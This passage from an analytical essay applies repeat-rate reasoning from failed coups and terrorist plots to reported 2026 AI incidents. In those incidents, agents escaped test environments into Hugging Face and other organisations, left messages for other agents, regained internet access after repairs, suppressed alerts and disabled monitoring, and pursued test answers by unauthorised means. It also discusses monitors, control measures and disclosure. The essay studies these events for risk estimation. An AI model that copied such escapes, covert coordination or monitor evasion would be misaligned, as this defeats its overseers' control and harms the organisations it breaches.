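The list may omit a first failure. In January 2000 al-Qaeda tried to attack an American warship, the USS *The Sullivans*, in Yemen. The attackers' boat sank under the weight of its explosives, and American officials learned of the attempt only after the group had bombed another warship, the USS *Cole*, that October. The two attacks had the same organiser, method and port and were nine months apart, which makes them a much better example of success after failure than any of the four famous pairs. But until investigators discovered the first attempt, a list would have shown the *Cole* attack as a success at the first try.

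Invented plots also lower the rate, because a conspiracy that never existed adds to the list of failures but can have no sequel.

The record may also stop too soon. The economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which Geddes describes, ended in 1961. Prices had risen by 33 per cent in 1959, but by only 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, and Hirschman argued that rival groups would learn in time that inflation gained them nothing. Geddes's figures to 1972 show no sign that they had. Stopping early would have misled a historian of the Munich putsch in the opposite way. The Nazis won only 2.6 per cent of the vote in the parliamentary election of May 1928, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933*, so a study that ended that year would reasonably have listed Hitler among the failures that led to nothing.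 The museum attributes his later rise partly to timing and "sheer luck".

The authorities may also take a first failure seriously and prevent a later success. Yousef was still trying to carry out another plan to bomb cargo aircraft when the police caught him.

The table applies these corrections one after another to the invented record to show how much each kind of error could matter.

| Step | Failures | Followed by success | Rate |
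|---|---|---|---|
| The list as it stands | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Remove 40 invented plots | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Set aside 40 failures from the record's last months, too recent for a sequel | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| Add 5 unrecorded failures that led to success | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| Suppose that the response had prevented half of all later successes, and undo it | 125 | 50 | 40% |

The first three corrections double the rate to 20 per cent, which is still far below the 67 per cent estimated from remembered cases. The 40 per cent in the last row estimates the rate if the authorities ignored every failure, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to respond at all. The 20 per cent is the right figure for forecasting what will happen under the usual response.

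If the list also omitted 100 failures that led to nothing, adding them would lower the rate from 20 per cent to 11 per cent (25 out of 225). Such failures are probably more likely to stay hidden than those that came before a famous success, because the success prompts investigators to search for earlier attempts, as the *Cole* attack did.

Statistical models can introduce another downward error. King and Zeng show that logistic regression, the usual method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, makes rare events look rarer than they are in small samples. For a simplified model, they give the approximate error in the logarithm of the odds as

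(π − 0.5) / (n × π × (1 − π)),

where π is the average chance of the event and n is the number of cases. With 200 failures and a 10 per cent chance, the error is −0.02, which hardly matters. With 100 failures and a 1 per cent chance, it is about −0.5, enough to turn 1 per cent into about 0.6. Simply dividing the number of successes by the number of failures does not have this problem.

### When the sequel is rare but terrible

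A reader could reasonably object that a low rate is no comfort if the rare success kills thousands. The September 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people, about 500 times as many as the 1993 bombing. If only one failed attack in 100 led to another on that scale, the expected number of later deaths would be 30 per failure, five times the number killed in 1993.

The expected loss after a failure is the chance of a later success multiplied by the average harm from such a success. Suppose that, of the 20 later successes in the invented record, 19 killed ten people each and one killed 3,000. The total is 3,190 deaths, or about 16 for each of the 200 failures, and the worst attack accounts for 15 of those 16. The objection is therefore right that a rare disaster can matter more than all the ordinary outcomes combined.

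Famous cases exaggerate the harm as well as the chance of a later success, since people remember one partly because it was terrible. Someone who reasons from them will multiply a 67 per cent chance by 3,000 deaths and expect 2,000 deaths after each failure, 125 times the true average of 16. This error matters even to an official who is determined to take failures seriously. If a response costs $2 million per failure and halves the chance of a later success, it saves eight lives on average, at $250,000 each. An official who expected 2,000 deaths would think it saved 1,000 lives and, at the same price per life, would be willing to spend $250 million on every failure. Over 200 failures, that would come to $50 billion instead of $400 million.

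A complete record can mislead in the opposite direction, because it may happen to contain no rare disasters. If one failure in 200 leads to a catastrophe on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that a list of 200 failures contains none. An analyst with such a list would see 20 small sequels and estimate one death per failure instead of 16. The worst cases from other countries and periods can help estimate the risk of catastrophe, provided that the analyst also counts the failures there that had no such sequel.

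An official can do better still by asking which failures could have led to a catastrophe. Suppose that plotters who wanted to kill as many people as possible were behind 50 of the 200 failures, and that these led to five of the later successes, including the one that killed 3,000. The expected loss is then 61 deaths for each of those 50 failures and one for each of the other 150. The first group accounts for almost all of the expected deaths, even though the rate of later success is 10 per cent in both. Yousef, who had wanted to bring down both towers, would have been in the first group.

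## What the human record says about AI warning shots

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out computer tasks without a person directing each step. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". The agents acted without authorisation, but they were looking for answers to the test and not trying to seize power. Every other incident described below was also an unauthorised act and not a takeover attempt. No AI system is known to have tried to seize power, so nobody can calculate how often one tries again after failing.

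The human rates can't substitute for AI rates, because they describe army officers facing rulers who had just survived a coup, and convicted terrorists whom the police were often watching. The method does carry over to AI, and there are enough incidents from 2026 to try asking who acts next, how soon, and after what response.

### What people expect after a failed attempt

titotal's argument that overconfident AI systems will strike first comes with a simulation. A thousand systems are secretly planning to defeat humanity, and each has to guess how many years of preparation it needs. The right answer is ten. The guesses average ten, with a standard deviation of two years, but the first attack comes from the system with the lowest guess, most often after about 3.8 years. It is badly premature and probably fails.

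This result depends on many independent guesses. If each system is as likely to guess too high as too low, the chance that none of n systems guesses too low is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten systems but one in eight for three. Copies of one model might all make the same guess, so a thousand copies of three models could behave like three systems. titotal accepts that the first attack might well come on time if there are only three plotters, but doubts that there will be so few.

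Coups partly fit the argument, since officers outside the political elite lead most attempts and fail more often than insiders. But about half of all attempts succeed, and Burkina Faso had five successful coups on Marshall's list with no failure before them, so a country cannot rely on its first plotters being incompetent.

titotal's idea that fear of a crackdown might set off further attacks has a human example in Zbiri's coup in Algeria. The West African count gives it only weak support, because the excess of repeats in the first year after a failure was small.

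People disagree most about whether a failed attack would bring an adequate response. titotal expects a strong one, and points out that the September 2001 attacks led to 20 years of airport passengers taking off their shoes. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* uses COVID-19 as a counterexample. The pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done little to prepare for another. The essay argues that an event will lead to restraint only if it comes early enough, happens suddenly, surprises people and makes a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it, and oppose further AI development instead of demanding more AI for defence.

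The July attack meets some of these conditions. It was sudden, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models. But it did not interrupt any service the public depends on, and people could easily conclude from it that companies need better AI to defend themselves.

Responses to failed coups and terrorist plots are a poor guide to how people will respond to AI warning shots. A president who survives a coup is protecting his own life and office, which is why Siaka Stevens had foreign troops guarding him within a week. After an AI incident, a company makes the first decisions, and it bears only part of the harm and loses money by stopping.

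Some people might not change their minds much even after a disaster. A forum post on warning shots describes a study, involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. They said they would raise it only to 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They were predicting their own reactions and could be wrong.

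The more familiar argument that a failed attempt is a rehearsal for a worse one relies on cases like Hitler's putsch, which seems to have been such a rehearsal. These cases are chosen for their outcome, so they cannot show how often a worse attempt follows. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a worse attempt because AI systems are improving so fast, which is a better reason because it does not depend on historical cases. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his September essay, in which he warned that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

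The record of coups has no comparable case, because officers' ability to stage coups does not double every year. Suppose that AI systems make five serious attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success within five years is 22 per cent. If the chance per attempt doubles every year, reaching 16 per cent in the fifth, the figure rises to 81 per cent. The first year is the same in both cases, so early failures cannot show whether the odds are rising. Amodei's warning describes what such a group could do but does not estimate how likely one is to do it.

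### The incidents of 2026

The earliest incidents come from OpenAI's own accounts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got past restrictions and posted results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and on 20 July reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

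Meanwhile, other research models were in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents, which were supposed to be working separately, and on 26 May one reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp the activity's significance. OpenAI logged the affected system as repaired on 8 July, but agents regained internet access the same day.

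Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, and by 19 July they had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the main model involved and delayed training its most advanced models. It began requiring automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in much of its research. Some of that research had resumed by late August.

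On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also seen activity exceed the intended limits of their evaluations. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) names the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anadolu Agency had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April.

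On 4 September outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September.

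Four days later, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's claim that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

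YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that by the end of that month Australia was investigating how an agent had reached non-public government files. The investigation became public after the September escape, but the agent may have reached the files before the escape.

In early October OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's lawsuit against the company as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The same month the AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model made by Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. This report's only source for that claim is a brief account in The Vanguard USA's *California AG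 Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, so the claim deserves less weight than the companies' own reports.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The company replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. It also agreed to let four outside research groups study some of its internal systems.

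There was also a false alarm in November. After technical failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators instead traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Including such suspicions would inflate a list of incidents, as would including plots that governments merely allege.

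### Which AI is the same actor?

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. A company can run thousands of copies at once, each working as a separate agent, and can later change the weights or train a successor. The repeat rate depends on whether a later attempt by another copy, a changed version or a successor counts as a repeat.

Copies of one research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Few individual copies tried again after being stopped, because each normally exists only for its own task, but if all copies are counted as one model, the attempts resumed almost at once. Copies share the same training but usually not the same memories, so a new copy has no record of an earlier one's failure. In July the agents got round this by leaving messages that let one agent continue where another had stopped.

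Even so, copies of a model did not all behave the same way. OpenAI quotes the written reasoning of some agents that found the messages, called the activity unethical and took no part. A single repeat rate for the model would average over agents that joined in and agents that did not.

The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused and retrained is harder to classify. A released prisoner is still the same person, however much he has changed, but a retrained model has different weights. It makes sense to count it as the same actor when judging whether the retraining worked, but as a new one when estimating how risky the original was.

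A later model from the same company might repeat the behaviour without inheriting any weights, because the company trains it in a similar way. Its closest human counterpart is probably the next class from the same military academy. Reinforcement learning scores an agent's results and makes whatever produced a high score more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and test the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to the main July model, and that the training then reinforced them. In such training, cheating becomes more frequent when it works but not when it fails. Holden found a similar asymmetry among hijackers but had to infer the mechanism.

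Models from different companies are more like plotters who don't know each other. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left a test and reached real organisations. Similar training and tests are a more likely cause of these cases than imitation, just as lax airport security might have been a more likely cause of hijackings.

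Models from different companies can still copy one another. After OpenAI's long-horizon model posted its results without permission, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came across them during an outside evaluation. According to OpenAI, Opus 4.7 used the results in its own entry and credited the source. It copied a method for training a small language model, not the breach, but a model could copy a breach in the same way.

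The next table applies these choices to the incidents.

| Who counts as the same actor | Response to the earlier act | Next known act | Wait after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents as a group | System repaired, 8 July | Internet access regained, 8 July | Less than a day |
| The long-horizon model after retraining | Access paused, then partly restored | None serious by 20 July | At least several weeks (censored) |
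| Any OpenAI model | Tests stopped and model locked away, 19–20 July | Alleged escape, 20 September | Two months at most |
| Any company's model | Different for each company | Several, with uncertain dates | Unknown |

On the day OpenAI reported that its long-horizon model had caused no further serious trouble, OpenAI's investigators connected other agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If these were different models, as the two accounts suggest, the repeat rate that summer was zero for the long-horizon model, but the company had another incident within weeks.

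Whether the behaviour recurs may depend more on the task than on the actor. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A company that gives a new model the same impossible tasks recreates the conditions for the earlier behaviour. In the terms used for coups, the cause would be a lasting condition, not an after-effect of the first attempt.

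### What ends a human campaign

Many human plotters do not try again because they are dead, in prison or too frightened, or because their organisation has fallen apart. These causes lower human repeat rates, and only some have a counterpart in AI.

Deleting a model's weights would be the equivalent of a plotter's death, but it works only if nobody else has a copy. A company cannot recall weights it has published. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach abilities similar to those of its July agents soon.

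Prison has a closer counterpart in AI. OpenAI locked away the weights of its July model and had earlier suspended access to the long-horizon one. Unlike a prison service, it could also put the model back into situations where it had misbehaved and see whether new safeguards stopped it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. The test used a small set of situations, which OpenAI could not recreate exactly.

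An AI company can do something similar to a purge by retraining a model, cutting off its internet access and monitoring it with other programs. As with coup-proofing, these measures may be better suited to stopping the last attempt than the next one. OpenAI tightened its system in early July without recognising that the agents were communicating, and the new version held for less than a day.

The fear that deters people has no clear counterpart in AI systems. In July some agents noted in their reasoning that an act was probably unauthorised and risky, but went ahead anyway. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. This training changes what the model tends to do, whereas deterrence makes it riskier for people to act on their wishes without changing those wishes.

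Training against bad behaviour could also create something like survivorship bias. In an online exchange about warning shots, one participant expected companies to gradually eliminate most failures until only the patient, deceptive ones remained. Visible incidents would then become rarer while the remaining danger became harder to see. The October report of agents disabling their monitoring shows why a quiet period is weak evidence of safety, although it does not show that training taught them to hide.

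Loss of members is the most important difference between terrorist groups and AI agents. Many terrorist groups end within a year, often because a few members give up or go to prison. AI agents do not lose interest, and no one has to recruit them, because the company starts new ones whenever it runs a test. The July group stopped acting when OpenAI ended the tests.

The human rates are therefore probably too low for a company that keeps running similar models on similar tasks. If the company stops running them, the rates are too high, because the models can't try again.

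### Counts without denominators

Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times nothing happened, but the public figures mostly count incidents, and they count different kinds. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

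| Figure | What it counts | Source | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Known cases of agents from three companies reaching outside organisations, July–August | Cross | Not given |
| 27 | Losses of control that OpenAI had made public by 16 November, as alleged | IBTimes UK | Not given |
| More than 80 | Losses of control during OpenAI's testing, as alleged | California Attorney General | Not given |
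| Tens of thousands | Security incidents under investigation | Mills | Not given |
| 10 | Test runs with unauthorised action on the live internet | Cross, on the UK AI Security Institute | 122 |

Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8 per cent in 10,000 runs, but 0.0008 per cent in ten million. The figure also covers events of varying seriousness, and IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the state's claims.

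Without a time window, any long list of incidents at one company will give an alarmingly high repeat rate. In a list of 80, every incident except the last was followed by another, so the rate is 79 out of 80, or 99 per cent.

The public list, by contrast, makes incidents look rarer than they are. If OpenAI disclosed 27 of 80 incidents, and those 27 were a random sample, the average wait between incidents would look about three times as long as it really was. The sample is probably not random, because an attack on another company is harder to keep quiet than a breach that stays inside.

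Late disclosure adds to the problem. Hugging Face made the July attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July. Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also reached four other services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI credits its own security alert of 19 July, while California alleges that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face.

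Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026), though the European Union's AI Act may. California also alleges that OpenAI has told dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents. Most of these cases had not been public, according to the news site Inc. Russia.

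A delay like this makes almost any response look effective. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and half become public at once and half three months later. A month after a company announces new safeguards, the public record will show five incidents for that month and ten for each month well before it. The safeguards will seem to have halved the number of incidents even if they did nothing. The full count for that month won't be public until three months later, when most people have stopped checking.

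According to Cross, agents in one study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Because the total number of runs is known, readers can estimate the uncertainty. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between about 5 and 14 per cent.

This figure measures how often an agent does something unauthorised on a fresh run, not how often it does so again after somebody has responded, so it is still not a repeat rate. It also applies only to the models, tasks and safeguards in that study. A rate per run is a poor guide to the rate for a company, because the chance of at least one unauthorised act grows with the number of runs. With an 8 per cent chance on each run, it is 57 per cent in ten runs and over 99.9 per cent in a hundred.

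### What a usable repeat rate would need

The first requirement is a definition of the event, and START's "out the door" rule could work for AI. An agent would count as having made an attempt once it acted to leave its test environment, even if a barrier stopped it, but not if it only considered leaving. Companies that monitor agents' reasoning can see more of the planning than the police usually see of a terrorist plot, so they could list plots separately from attempts. They would also need to record how serious each act was, so that a file sent to the wrong place doesn't count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

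A repeat rate for AI also has to state what unit it measures. The most useful unit is probably a particular version of a model running under a particular set of safeguards, since changing either can change the behaviour. Separate rates could then cover the company's later models and other companies' models. An official deciding whether to let a model back into use needs the rate for that model, while a regulator deciding whether to license the company needs the rate for everything it trains.

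A five-year window makes sense for coups but not for models that companies replace within months. Calendar time is a poor measure in any case, because a thousand copies of a model can do years of work in a day. It would be better to count runs, or the hours agents have worked, since the last response. OpenAI's statement that it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks includes neither figure. When an event has not happened in n independent runs, its true rate is probably below about 3/n. That limit is about 3 per cent after 100 runs without trouble and about 0.03 per cent after 10,000.

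The denominator should include every run in which the agent could have done something unauthorised. Keeping full records of every run might be impractical, but King and Zeng's method for studying rare events such as wars would work here. A company could keep records of every incident and of a random sample of perhaps five times as many uneventful runs, along with the total number of runs. An analyst could then estimate the overall rate and find out which conditions raise it, such as impossible tasks or contact with other agents.

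Finally, the record has to show what the company did after each incident and when. Unlike people who study coups, AI researchers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without a safeguard. OpenAI did this after the July attack and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Confirming an improvement that large takes many runs. If a safeguard cut an 8 per cent rate to a hundredth of that, testers would need roughly 3,700 runs without an incident to be reasonably sure the rate was that low.

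It also matters who chooses the runs. OpenAI is admitting four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo, which will look for signs of sabotage by models, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold some material. If OpenAI already knows how those models behaved when it agrees to open them, a rate based on them will be biased by selection on the outcome, as the famous pairs are.
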